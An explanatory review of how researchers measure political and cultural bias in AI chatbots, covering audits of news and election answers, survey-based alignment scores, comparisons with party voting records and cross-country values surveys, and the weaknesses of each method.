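Many questions mix facts with values. The EBU's journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Whether Orbán's government passed a particular law is a matter of fact, but whether he is a dictator depends partly on the word's meaning and partly on a moral judgement. A tester can score the claims about laws without scoring whether the answer calls him a dictator.

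### Audits of news and election answers

Large audits in 2025 and 2026 found many factual errors but mostly reported only how often they occurred. NewsGuard's *One-Year AI Audit Progress Report* (2025) tested how often chatbots repeat false claims in the news. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a study of voting information conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, which NPR reported on shortly before the November 2026 US midterms.

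| Audit | Design | Main result | Rate or direction of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU and BBC | 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 core questions to four assistants; journalists rated 2,709 answers | 20% had significant accuracy problems, and 45% a significant problem of some kind | Rate |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Questions about false claims in the news, put to ten chatbots | 35% of answers spread the claim, up from 18% a year earlier | Rate |
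| Forum AI | 3,136 prompts to four chatbots; 12,542 answers | About 30% contained a factual error | Rate |
| De la Fuente and colleagues | Election questions for ten US states, put to six models in English and Spanish; 2,400 answers | 12% of English answers to ordinary voting questions were outdated or inaccurate | Rate |
| Study reported by NPR, via Bot Mutiny | Voting questions to seven chatbots, October 2026 | 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could mislead a voter | Rate |

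In three of these audits, Claude did worse than ChatGPT, and each chatbot's results were similar across the audits. Forum AI found errors in 9% of ChatGPT's answers and 41% of Claude's. In the study that NPR reported, ChatGPT was wrong or outdated about one time in ten and Claude one time in three. De la Fuente and colleagues found that 11% of answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 36% from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 were not both accurate and complete. They tested the models that each company offers for free, so the gap may partly reflect which models the companies give away. Anthropic said it would welcome a chance to review Forum AI's data, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). These audits don't show that Claude's factual errors favor one side more than ChatGPT's do.

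Many of the errors have no obvious political direction. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the date of the midterms as 4 November, a day late, which could cause a voter of any party to miss the election. Other errors clearly have a political direction. When Forum AI asked for a comparison of childcare costs, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made errors that exaggerated how unusual the United States is, by overstating American costs, understating foreign ones or misreading international benchmarks. The auditors picked this one example, so it can't establish a general lean.

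Forum AI did count how often answers leaned left or right for a separate fault, failures of neutrality, which include taking a side on a contested question. ChatGPT's failures leaned left about 16 times as often as right, and those of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, leaned right four times as often as left. These ratios don't measure the direction of factual errors. ChatGPT had the most lopsided failures of neutrality but also the fewest factual errors.

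NewsGuard audited how often chatbots cite left-leaning and right-leaning sites, and two of its analysts described the audit in Politico magazine in September 2026. They asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues covered by 12 "pink slime" sites, partisan websites that pose as independent local news. Six of the sites leaned left and six leaned right. The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3% of 168 answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%, according to the analysts, as quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026).

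The analysts suggest that the left-leaning sites may post far more often. If those sites published three times as many relevant articles, a chatbot that picked articles at random would cite them about three times as often. Articles on partisan sites can also be accurate, so the finding doesn't show that the answers contained more errors in the left's favour. It is still worrying, because only one of the 168 answers mentioned that a site it cited was partisan.

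### Studies that measured direction

A few smaller studies looked at which side a model's errors or corrections favour. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) asked about German parties using loaded questions, which take a false claim for granted. A GPT model rejected false claims about the far-right AfD more firmly than those about other parties, even where its knowledge of the subject was poor. Where its knowledge was good, it did best on claims about the AfD (57%), followed by the left-wing Die Linke (52%), so the pattern may depend more on how extreme a party is than on whether it is left or right. Firmer rejection does not necessarily hurt the AfD either, since rejecting a damaging falsehood would help it.

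Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) measured direction more fully in *Directional Hallucinations*. They took 21,727 US political news articles from 2012 to 2022, which experts had labelled left, centre or right, and had a model write one neutral question about each. Four models then answered each question using only the article. One program flagged every sentence in the answers that the article did not support, and another classified the flagged sentences in answers about left and right articles as left-leaning or right-leaning.

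Overall, 67.5% of the unsupported sentences leaned left. Even for right-leaning articles, the share was 63.2%. How often a model made errors was largely unrelated to their political direction. A small DeepSeek model produced unsupported sentences nearly three times as often as OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (21.3% against 7.8%), but the left-leaning shares were similar, at 69.8% and 66.9%. The models tended to make errors where their next-word predictions were uncertain. In two of the three models the researchers could test for this, greater uncertainty also made left-leaning content more likely.

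This study checks sentences against the article rather than against the truth, so a sentence that the article doesn't support may still be correct. The result shows a lean in what models add to a text. The four models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

The program that sorted sentences into left and right is a bigger worry. It was trained on whole articles, was far from perfect even on those, and could not label a sentence neutral. The published figures imply that it labelled about 70% of the unsupported sentences from left-leaning articles as left-leaning, not much more than the 63% from right-leaning ones. Either the models lean left whatever the article's leaning, or the program tends to label short sentences left-leaning. Wang and colleagues argue that random misclassification would only weaken their result, but acknowledge that they can't fully rule out the program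 being more accurate for one side than the other. Running the program on the sentences that the articles did support would help show which explanation is right. If it also labelled 63% of the supported sentences from right-leaning articles as left-leaning, the apparent lean would probably come from the program.

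## Distance from a group's opinions

When a question has no true answer, testers can use a reference group's opinions as the standard. They ask a chatbot questions from an opinion survey and compare its answers with the group's. By this standard, the chatbot is biased if its answers differ systematically.

### The alignment score

The usual method comes from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* It has four steps:

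1. Find the spread of the model's answers. The tester shows the model a multiple-choice question with lettered options and reads off the probability that the model gives to each letter as its next token. If the company doesn't reveal these probabilities, the tester can ask the question many times and count the answers. The tester leaves out any option to refuse, and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.
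2. Measure how far this spread is from the group's. The options must have a natural order, such as from "not at all" to "a great deal". The Wasserstein distance, W, is the least movement that turns one spread into the other. Moving a tenth of the answers by one option adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them by two options adds 0.2.
3. Divide W by the number of options minus one. That is the largest distance possible, which occurs when all the model's answers are at one end of the scale and all the group's are at the other.
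4. Subtract the result from 1.

With N options, this gives:

alignment score = 1 − W ÷ (N − 1)

A score of 1 means that the two spreads are identical. Testers usually report the average score over all the questions in a survey.

In an invented example, a survey asks two equally large groups of voters whether to raise the retirement age, and they can answer "no", "unsure" or "yes". In group A, the shares of voters giving each answer are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In group B, they are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The shares for the whole population are therefore 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35.

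Suppose 0.5 of a model's answers are "no", 0.4 are "unsure" and 0.1 are "yes". To match group A's answers, the tester moves 0.1 from "unsure" to "no", so W is 0.1 and the score is 1 − 0.1 ÷ 2 = 0.95. To match group B's, the tester moves 0.4 from "no" to "yes", two options away, and 0.1 from "unsure" to "yes". W is then 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.9, and the score is 0.55. The table compares this model, which leans toward group A, with one that always picks the middle option and one that picks at random.

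| | No, unsure, yes | Score with A | Score with B | Score with the population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning model | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Middle model | 0, 1, 0 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Random model | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

The middle model is equally far from both groups, and its average answer equals the population's. But it represents the population worse than the leaning model does, because 70% of people take a side and its answers never do. The leaning model even represents the population slightly better than group A, which scores 0.75. Favouring one group and failing to represent the public are therefore separate faults, and a model can have either without the other.

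Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because it takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always answers "not at all". Measures such as the KL divergence treat the two models as equally wrong. Researchers still use the method. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, applies it to a ten-point scale and divides the distance by 9, the largest distance possible on that scale.

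### Language models and American opinion

Santurkar and colleagues took 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls, on topics from abortion to automation. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with those of the US public and of 60 demographic groups. Every group was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

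The researchers also compared models that had only been through pretraining with models that companies had adapted using human feedback. Two of OpenAI's models show the difference:

| Reference group | davinci (pretraining only) | text-davinci-003 (with human feedback) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
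| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

The newer model matched the opinions of both liberals and conservatives less well than the older one did, but the decline was larger for conservatives. The usual summary, that human feedback made the models more liberal, is therefore true only in a relative sense.

text-davinci-003 scored worse with every group largely because its answers barely varied. On most questions it gave one option a probability above 99%, whereas people disagree even within a party. On contentious topics its answers resembled the most common answers of liberals and moderates. For example, its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99%. A tester who looked only at each group's most common answer would have judged the model highly representative of Democrats.

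*ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) offers an explanation for this loss of variety. Suppose that 60% of users hold one view and 40% the opposite, and that training rewards a model when its answer matches the view of a user it knows nothing about. If the model always gives the majority's view, it matches 60% of users. If it gives each view as often as users hold it, it matches only 52% (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training would therefore push it towards always giving the majority's view, and its alignment score with these users would fall from 1 to 0.6. The argument doesn't prove that this happened, but it shows how a model can end up giving only the majority's view even if its training text represents everyone fairly. In the paper's tests, GPT-4 and three Llama models heavily underrepresented minority opinions when they answered survey questions about abortion and immigration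 in the role of various Americans.

The people who gave the feedback may explain the direction of the shift. OpenAI's adapted models were closest to the views of liberal, well-educated and well-paid people. The raters OpenAI described in an earlier paper were mostly young and had degrees. Almost none were over 65, a group that all nine models represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues warn that this shows only a resemblance between the raters and the people whose views the models matched, because OpenAI has not published who rated its commercial models.

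The gaps between groups in these scores are small. For instance, text-davinci-003 scored only 0.038 higher with liberals than with conservatives. But each score is an average over many questions, and the two groups may answer some of them almost identically, which shrinks the average gap. In the invented example, the leaning model scored 0.40 higher with group A than with group B. If the survey had nine more questions on which the groups agreed, the average gap would be 0.04. A gap of about 0.04 could therefore come from a slight lean on every question or a strong lean on a tenth of them.

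### Averages, random answers and combinations of views

Some researchers compare a model only with a group's average answer. The middle model is perfect by that measure, but it scores only 0.65 when the tester compares the full spread of answers. The choice of measure also matters for real models. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models a survey of values and measured their distance from human answers both ways. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at 0.47. The correlation was 0.28 for one Llama model, so a tester could easily reach different conclusions about that model depending on the measure.

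How the tester collects the answers can matter even more. One of the four, a Mistral model, wrote out its reasoning before each answer. When the software sampled the model's words in the usual way, its answers were about as close to the American average as those of another Western country. When the software always took the most probable next word, the model's answers were further from the American average than Iranians' answers are. Libovický recommends sampling dozens of answers, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

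Another weakness is that random answers can score well. The random model in the table scores 0.98 with the population on the retirement age because the population happens to be almost evenly split. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) found this problem in practice. The researchers gave 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's yearly survey, about matters such as health insurance and employment. The models tended to pick whichever option was labelled A. Once the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, most models' answers were close to random, and the models seemed to best represent whichever group had the most evenly spread answers.

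This may explain the earlier result that models with only pretraining matched poorer Americans best. OpenAI's ada, for instance, scored 0.833 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.807 with those earning $100,000 or more. Santurkar and colleagues thought the models might be imitating the people who write on the internet, but the same pattern would appear if poorer respondents' answers were more evenly spread. Shuffling the options, as they did in one check, removes the preference for the letter A but can't distinguish these explanations. Testers could do so by scoring a random model alongside the real ones. If the random model also matched poorer respondents best, the pattern would not be evidence of an opinion. Evenly spread answers are a less convincing explanation for a model such as text-davinci-003, which put nearly all its probability on a single option for most questions.

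A high alignment score also doesn't guarantee that the model's answers to different questions are correlated as people's are. Suppose half of a population wants both higher taxes and more immigration, and the other half wants neither. A model that picks each answer at random, with equal odds, scores a perfect 1 on both questions. Yet half of its pairs of answers favor one policy but not the other, which nobody in this population does. Libovický tested for this by comparing correlations between answers to different questions. The Mistral setup that came closest to Americans on individual questions differed more from them in its pattern of correlations than any two of the countries he compared differed from each other.

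The tester has to choose the reference group. A model that matches a country's average can match some of its people much better than others. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) tested ten commercial models in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* and found such differences between European groups defined by education, income, occupation and religion.

### Comparisons with political parties

Political parties are a convenient reference group because they state their positions publicly. Studies like that of Exler and colleagues use online questionnaires, which usually have only a few dozen statements, to compare models with parties. Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, used real votes instead. They collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from the Norwegian and 2,480 from the Spanish.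 They kept only the part of each motion that proposed an action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language. They then told language models to vote for or against each proposal. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain, as members of parliament can there.

In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with right-wing parties, such as the Dutch PVV and Spain's Vox. Rewording the instructions changed some of the smaller models' votes but not the overall pattern. The models, the best known of which are GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, are old or small by late 2026 standards.

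A model can agree with a party often without having any political lean. A model that voted for every motion would agree most with whichever party votes for motions most often. Comparing the models with a dummy that always votes in favour would show how much of their agreement comes from a tendency to vote in favour. A party's votes are also an imperfect guide to its supporters' opinions, because parties in a coalition sometimes vote for things their voters dislike.

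A second experiment by the same researchers largely avoids both problems. They repeated each motion with the name of a party attached and counted how the model's support changed:

party-name effect = (votes for with the name − votes for without it) ÷ number of motions × 100

If a model supports 60 of 100 unattributed motions, but only 48 of them when told they come from Vox, the effect is −12. Chen and colleagues found that in all three countries, GPT-4o mini became clearly less supportive of motions when they were attributed to right-wing parties. The results for some other models were less political. Llama 2, for instance, became more supportive of motions from nearly every Spanish party. Because the motions are the same each time, a general tendency to vote in favour can't explain why one party's name lowers support more than another's. The experiment's standard is that the same motion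 should get the same vote whoever proposes it, so it doesn't measure distance from anyone's opinions.

Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested newer models on tasks closer to everyday use. Before Sweden's election in September 2026, they combined 107 policy proposals, such as adopting the euro, with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. They worded each task in a neutral, a positive and a negative way, and gave the resulting 24,717 prompts to each of six models.

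A grader rated each text on a scale from −2 (only arguments against the proposal) to +2 (only arguments for it). A model's position on a proposal is the average rating of its texts in the neutral wording. For 97 of the proposals, Swedish voting-advice websites had recorded each party's position as −2, −1, +1 or +2. The distance between a model and a party is the average gap between their positions.

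For example, one proposal was that Sweden should introduce a third legal gender. Of Grok's texts, 12 were mostly or entirely in favour, 25 were neutral and 37 were mostly or entirely against, which gave Grok a position of −0.46. The Liberals were at −1, so Grok was 0.54 away from them. It was 1.54 away from the Social Democrats and three right-wing parties, all at −2, and 2.46 away from the three parties at +2.

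Across all 97 proposals, the Social Democrats were the closest party to every model, at distances between 1.45 and 1.52. But other parties were nearly as close. Grok's distances from the Social Democrats and from the Moderates, the main centre-right party, differed by only about 0.002. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release about the study, reports that the models' answers did not benefit any single party.

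That conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence, because finding no significant difference doesn't show that the distances are equal. The measure is also awkward in that no party can have a position of zero. A model that wrote perfectly balanced texts would have a position of zero on every proposal, so its distance from each party would be the average strength of that party's answers. It would seem closest to whichever party most often chose the milder options, whatever that party's politics. This matters most for OpenAI's model, whose texts were mainly neutral on 77 of the 107 proposals.

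The models also tended strongly to argue for whatever was proposed. With the neutral wording, no model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals. The five models other than Grok averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender but also +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although these proposals come from opposite political sides. This is probably because even the neutral wording could invite support. The researchers' example of this wording is a request for an argumentative essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", so a model that follows it will appear to support the euro.

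This tendency can't explain Grok's scores of −0.46 and +1.92 on the same two proposals. Both are more conservative than the other models' averages, although the first is lower and the second is higher. Grok also wrote more favourably about deporting foreigners for minor offences (+1.43, compared with +0.63 for the others) and about several other strict policies on crime and migration. These comparisons are better evidence of a lean than the party distances, which nearly hide it by averaging over 97 proposals. The main remaining doubt is about the grader's ratings, which Bruinsma and colleagues had not finished checking against human ones when they published.

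Whether a model is judged biased depends on where the parties stand as well as on what the model writes. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar American study, all the models were closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that this is partly because Sweden is further left than the United States. If so, similar answers could be centrist in Sweden and left-wing in the United States.

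### Errors that change direction from question to question

A lean towards one group should show up on many different questions. Boelaert and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Machine Bias* that language models can't yet stand in for people in opinion polls. On each topic, the models' answers had a strong bias and little variance, but the bias varied at random from one topic to the next.

Li and colleagues explain that this result counts against what Boelaert and colleagues call the social bias hypothesis, which holds that models misrepresent the public because some groups are overrepresented in their training data. If that were right, the errors should keep favouring the same groups, but in this research they mostly didn't.

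Whether such errors count as "bias" depends on how many questions the claim covers. Suppose a model always overstates support for group A's side by 20 percentage points on five questions, one of them about pensions, and support for group B's side by 20 points on five others. Like the chatbot that overstates unemployment and understates inflation, it is biased on each question but favours neither side overall. It would be true to say that the model is biased on pensions. A tester who asked only the first five questions would also have good data that the model takes group A's side, but that claim would be false because the other five questions lean equally towards group B.

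Random errors can also make a model's answers seem to reflect a particular group's opinions. If a tester compares a model with 60 groups, one of them will be the closest even if the errors have no pattern. A finding that a model's answers are closest to those of well-paid graduates, for example, means little until the tester shows that the same group is still the closest on a new set of questions.

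Santurkar and colleagues similarly split their questions into 23 topics. For each model, they calculated how often the group it was closest to overall was also the closest on a single topic. The results ranged from 39% to 62%. A model that was equally likely to be closest to any of five ideological groups would match its overall result about 20% of the time, though some categories had fewer or more groups. Text-davinci-003, for example, was closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion. The models' leanings therefore varied by topic, but not completely at random.

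These results don't necessarily conflict with the left-wing lean in the parliamentary votes. Parties in parliament spend much of their time on issues that divide left from right, so even a modest lean in a model can show up in many votes. Opinion polls also ask about things like technology and family life, where a political lean may have little effect on the answers. The tasks also differed. Boelaert and colleagues studied models as substitutes for survey respondents, while Chen and colleagues gave their models no person to imitate. A model might imitate people badly in unpredictable ways and still lean left when it isn't imitating anyone. The machine bias result is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that a model represents the views of a certain income or age group than to the claim that it leans left on party politics.

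Some newer models are fairly good at imitating groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 on 382 differences between groups in recent opinion surveys. For 14% to 20% of these, the models missed the difference by giving the group exactly the national figure. For the rest, they got the direction right 87% to 88% of the time. These results don't show which group the two models are closest to when they aren't asked to imitate one, because a model can predict a group's opinions without expressing the same opinions itself.

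### Whether a chatbot should mirror a population

An alignment score is a criticism only if the chatbot ought to match the group. The best argument that it should match the public is that millions of people consult the same few chatbots, so if these consistently give the opinions of well-paid liberal graduates, they may make those opinions seem more widespread than they are. Santurkar and colleagues add that refusing to answer doesn't avoid the problem, because in their view even a refusal expresses an opinion.

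They nevertheless describe their score as a probe and warn developers not to treat it as a target. No model can match Democrats and Republicans at once on an issue that divides them. Some groups hold racist views, which developers have good reason not to reproduce. Many survey questions also involve facts. If a third of the public believes something false about vaccines, a chatbot that repeats it a third of the time will match the public perfectly but give false information to a third of the people who ask.

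The score makes most sense when a model is used to represent a population, for example to predict the results of a poll, because the aim is then to reproduce the spread of answers. It makes less sense for a chatbot that talks to one person at a time. To get a perfect score in the retirement example, the chatbot would have to tell 35% of its users that the retirement age should not rise, 35% that it should, and the rest that it is unsure. Each user would get an opinion at random, without being told that others got a different one. Most users would probably be better served by hearing how opinion is divided and what the main arguments are, but the survey has no option for that answer.

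## Reflecting the outlook of one culture or ideology

A chatbot can also be biased because its answers match one group's views too closely. In this sense, an answer reflects the outlook of a culture or ideology if it relies on an assumption that one group accepts and others reject, without attributing it to that group. The chatbot is biased if these unattributed assumptions keep coming from the same group.

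*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) presented three chatbots with a dilemma in which the user has a career opportunity in another country but is the eldest child of aging parents who need regular support. The younger siblings cannot manage alone, and the community thinks the eldest has a duty to stay. A chatbot might reply that the user has only one life, should not let other people's expectations decide, and can send money home. No sentence in this reply is false, but it treats the career as what the user really wants and the duty as outside pressure, which is an individualist assumption. Many people see caring for their parents as an obligation, whatever they want for themselves. A reply that told the user to stay because that is what eldest children do would reflect the opposite assumption. A chatbot could avoid both by explaining that the choice depends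 on how much weight the user gives to the duty, and then going through the practical options.

Factual errors differ from reflecting one culture's outlook because evidence can correct them for everyone. If the chatbot wrongly says that the parents could get a visa, individualists and collectivists can agree that it made a mistake, but evidence about visas can't settle what an eldest child owes. Speaking openly for a group is also different. If the user asks what a traditional Confucian would advise, the chatbot can answer that the eldest should stay, and that answer is judged by whether it describes Confucians accurately. A model can also be far from every group's views, and so have low alignment scores with all of them, without reflecting anyone's outlook.

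### Comparisons between countries

Researchers mostly look for this bias indirectly, by checking which countries' people give answers similar to the model's. The usual source of people's answers is the World Values Survey, which asks representative samples of adults in dozens of countries about religion, family, trust and politics, mainly in face-to-face interviews.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Which Humans?*, gave the survey to one of OpenAI's GPT models, sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The model's answers were closest to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany, and furthest from those from countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. The further a country was culturally from the United States, the more weakly its average answers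 correlated with the model's (r = −0.70 across 49 nations). The researchers call this pattern a WEIRD bias, after societies that are Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic.

The resemblance was even more strongly related to a country's income per person and its score on the UN's Human Development Index (0.85 for each). The result is therefore at least as consistent with the model resembling people in rich countries as with it resembling Americans in particular.

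Another of their tests shows that a cultural assumption can appear in answers to questions that don't mention values. People see three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and say which two are most closely related. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo is used on hair. People in WEIRD societies are more likely to pick the two words in the same category. Over twenty such sets, the model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

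In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compiled 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international polls. They gave these to an Anthropic model and compared the probabilities it assigned to the answer options with the distribution of people's answers in each country. The model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

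A model's answers can be closer to Americans' than to those of any other nationality and still differ widely from them. When Durmus and colleagues asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, whereas 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model was about 40 percentage points from the Americans, who were only about 7 points from the Turks. Its answer looks more like a democratic ideal that many Americans don't share than like American opinion.

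Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, found that the values of five GPT models resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They placed the models on a map with two axes, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) report in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* that the map is based on ten survey questions and 107 countries. They repeated the test with twelve models, two of which refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four from China, all landed in the self-expression half. Most of these models are small or old, but one is Claude Sonnet 4.6. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) likewise found that a multilingual model's moral judgements matched people's values best in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized,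 rich and democratic) countries.

Jeripity Venkata tested newer models on advice, which is closer to ordinary use. He gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ten dilemmas, for users from ten countries, and collected 840 answers. Two graders scored each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and he subtracted the country's score on a related survey question from the answer's score. On average, the answers were 0.76 points more individualist than the survey scores. The gap was largest for a woman whose husband wants her to give up her career (+1.85). The advice was more individualist than the survey on eight of the ten topics, including the eldest child's dilemma, but more deferential when the user wanted to challenge a manager (−0.26).

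The figure of 0.76 means less than it seems to, because the survey answers and the advice are scored on different scales. On the question about divorce, for instance, Japan's survey score is 5.00 and Nigeria's is 1.00. If these were on the same scale as the advice, every Japanese respondent would have to have given the most individualist answer possible. Accepting divorce is also only loosely related to what someone would advise about an arranged marriage. The grading instructions also named the user's country, so graders may have scored the same advice differently for an Indian and a German. Asking people in each country to write advice on the same dilemmas, and grading it without naming the country, would give a much better comparison.

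### Results that change with the question's format

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that a model's apparent culture may be a product of the test. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from the set that Durmus and colleagues had compiled. They then reversed the order of the options, or asked for the option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Listing "very important" last instead of first could therefore make a model's answers seem to match those of a different country.

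Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding by other researchers that GPT-4o values human lives differently depending on nationality. Those researchers had made the model choose between saving people in one country and saving people in another. When Khan and colleagues offered four options, each favouring one of the two countries, GPT-4o again ranked the countries. When they added a fifth option, "no preference", it chose that option for every pair. The ranking may still matter for a program that has to decide whom to help first, but it is poor evidence about ordinary answers, in which a chatbot can decline to rank anyone.

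They also found that a model's position on one or two cultural dimensions, such as individualism, poorly predicted how it grouped countries on all six dimensions they used. The same was true of the human data, so short questionnaires are unreliable for people as well as for models.

There are good reasons to think that tests of cultural alignment measure something, and Khan and colleagues do not claim that the tests are fundamentally invalid. A tester can average over different orders of the answer options, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, and a lean that appears across many formats is still a bias.

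Nguyen and Ahmad found both a common lean and a great deal of noise. For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated answers + spread over rewordings) ÷ spread between models

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). Changing only the tone of the instructions moved one Mistral model by 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to that between some countries. A claim that one model is closer to Sweden than another is therefore unreliable unless the tester has tried several wordings.

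A high ratio isn't evidence against a shared lean, however, because the ratio also rises when models give similar answers. Suppose that on a ten-point question about divorce, twelve models' average answers are all close to 8, with a spread of 0.2, while the average in some country is 3. If each model's answers vary by 0.5 with repetition and rewording, the ratio is 2.5. The test then can't distinguish one model from another, but all twelve give answers that are clearly more accepting of divorce than those of people in that country.

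### Descriptions of political figures

Testers can avoid many problems with multiple-choice questions by looking at what a model writes when nobody asks for its opinion. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in each of the six official United Nations languages that the model supported. They showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They averaged the ratings of figures with similar politics, such as supporters of the European Union.

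The results varied with the language of the question. In English, French and Spanish, the models were relatively favourable to figures associated with human rights, equality and multiculturalism. In Russian, they were relatively favourable to figures who supported Russia or criticised the West. The developer's region made a similar difference. Buyl and colleagues found the greatest contrast between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably, while the Chinese models mostly preferred Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

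Models from the same country also differed. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures with progressive social views, and Grok was more favourable to those who stressed national sovereignty. National culture therefore can't be the whole explanation. The study's title attributes the differences to the creators' ideology, but Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes. Because each model rated its own descriptions, some of the differences may come from how the models rate text rather than how they write it. Using a single grader for all the descriptions would help to separate the two.

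Buyl and colleagues decline to call any of the models biased, because they think there is no neutral position to measure bias from. That is a good reason not to treat the average of 19 models as the neutral centre. But a reader can still notice an unmarked assumption without a neutral centre. If one model calls an activist a brave defender of freedom and another calls him a criminal agitator, each states one side's judgement without attributing it. A description avoids this if it reports what he did, who admires him for it and who condemns him.

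### National sides in international conflicts

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, looked for the stage of training at which national leanings appear. They tested seven small models, each before and after post-training. They described incidents between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less justifiably. A model that really favours a country should name it for the first question and its opponent for the second.

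After pretraining alone, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Post-training moved all three Western models against China and three of the four Chinese models towards it. The change was largest in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which went from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour and was the only model to end up with a clear pro-China leaning. This is strong evidence that post-training can create a national leaning. The evidence that developers generally instil their own country's view is weaker, because six of the seven models moved that way and chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in eight.

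Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, instead compared longer legal analyses. They wrote 61 scenarios about possible war crimes and other violations of international law, and swapped the roles of two countries in each. For example, Russia might attack Ukraine in one version and Ukraine attack Russia in the other, with all other facts the same. Seven models had to classify the act legally, rate its severity, defend the attacker or defend the target. A grader then scored the inconsistency between the two answers from 0 (none) to 3 on each of wording, severity, depth of argument, legal standards and responsibility, for a maximum of 15.

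Even two answers about the same country differ somewhat. To measure this, the researchers reworded only the opening line of some prompts and kept the countries the same. For countries in conflict or political tension, this change produced an average score of 2.54, compared with 3.78 when they swapped the countries. About two-thirds of the apparent bias was therefore ordinary inconsistency, and the swap added 1.24 points. For fictional countries and pairs with no recent conflict, such as France and Germany, the swap added 0.57. This design is one of the better answers to the reliability objection because it compares the effect of nationality with the effect of an irrelevant change.

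All seven models treated pairs of countries less evenly when the pair involved conflict or tension. Part of the difference came from models rejecting the premise of a scenario. One Qwen model did this for only one of the two countries in 22.3% of these pairs. Both Qwen models were also especially uneven when China was involved.

The direction of an uneven score also matters, because unevenness alone doesn't show whose outlook a model reflects. The table gives the clearest cases, with the results of all seven models combined.

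| Countries | Pairs of answers favouring the first | Favouring the second | Favouring neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine and Russia | 176 | 28 | 48 |
| Israel and Iran | 171 | 22 | 66 |
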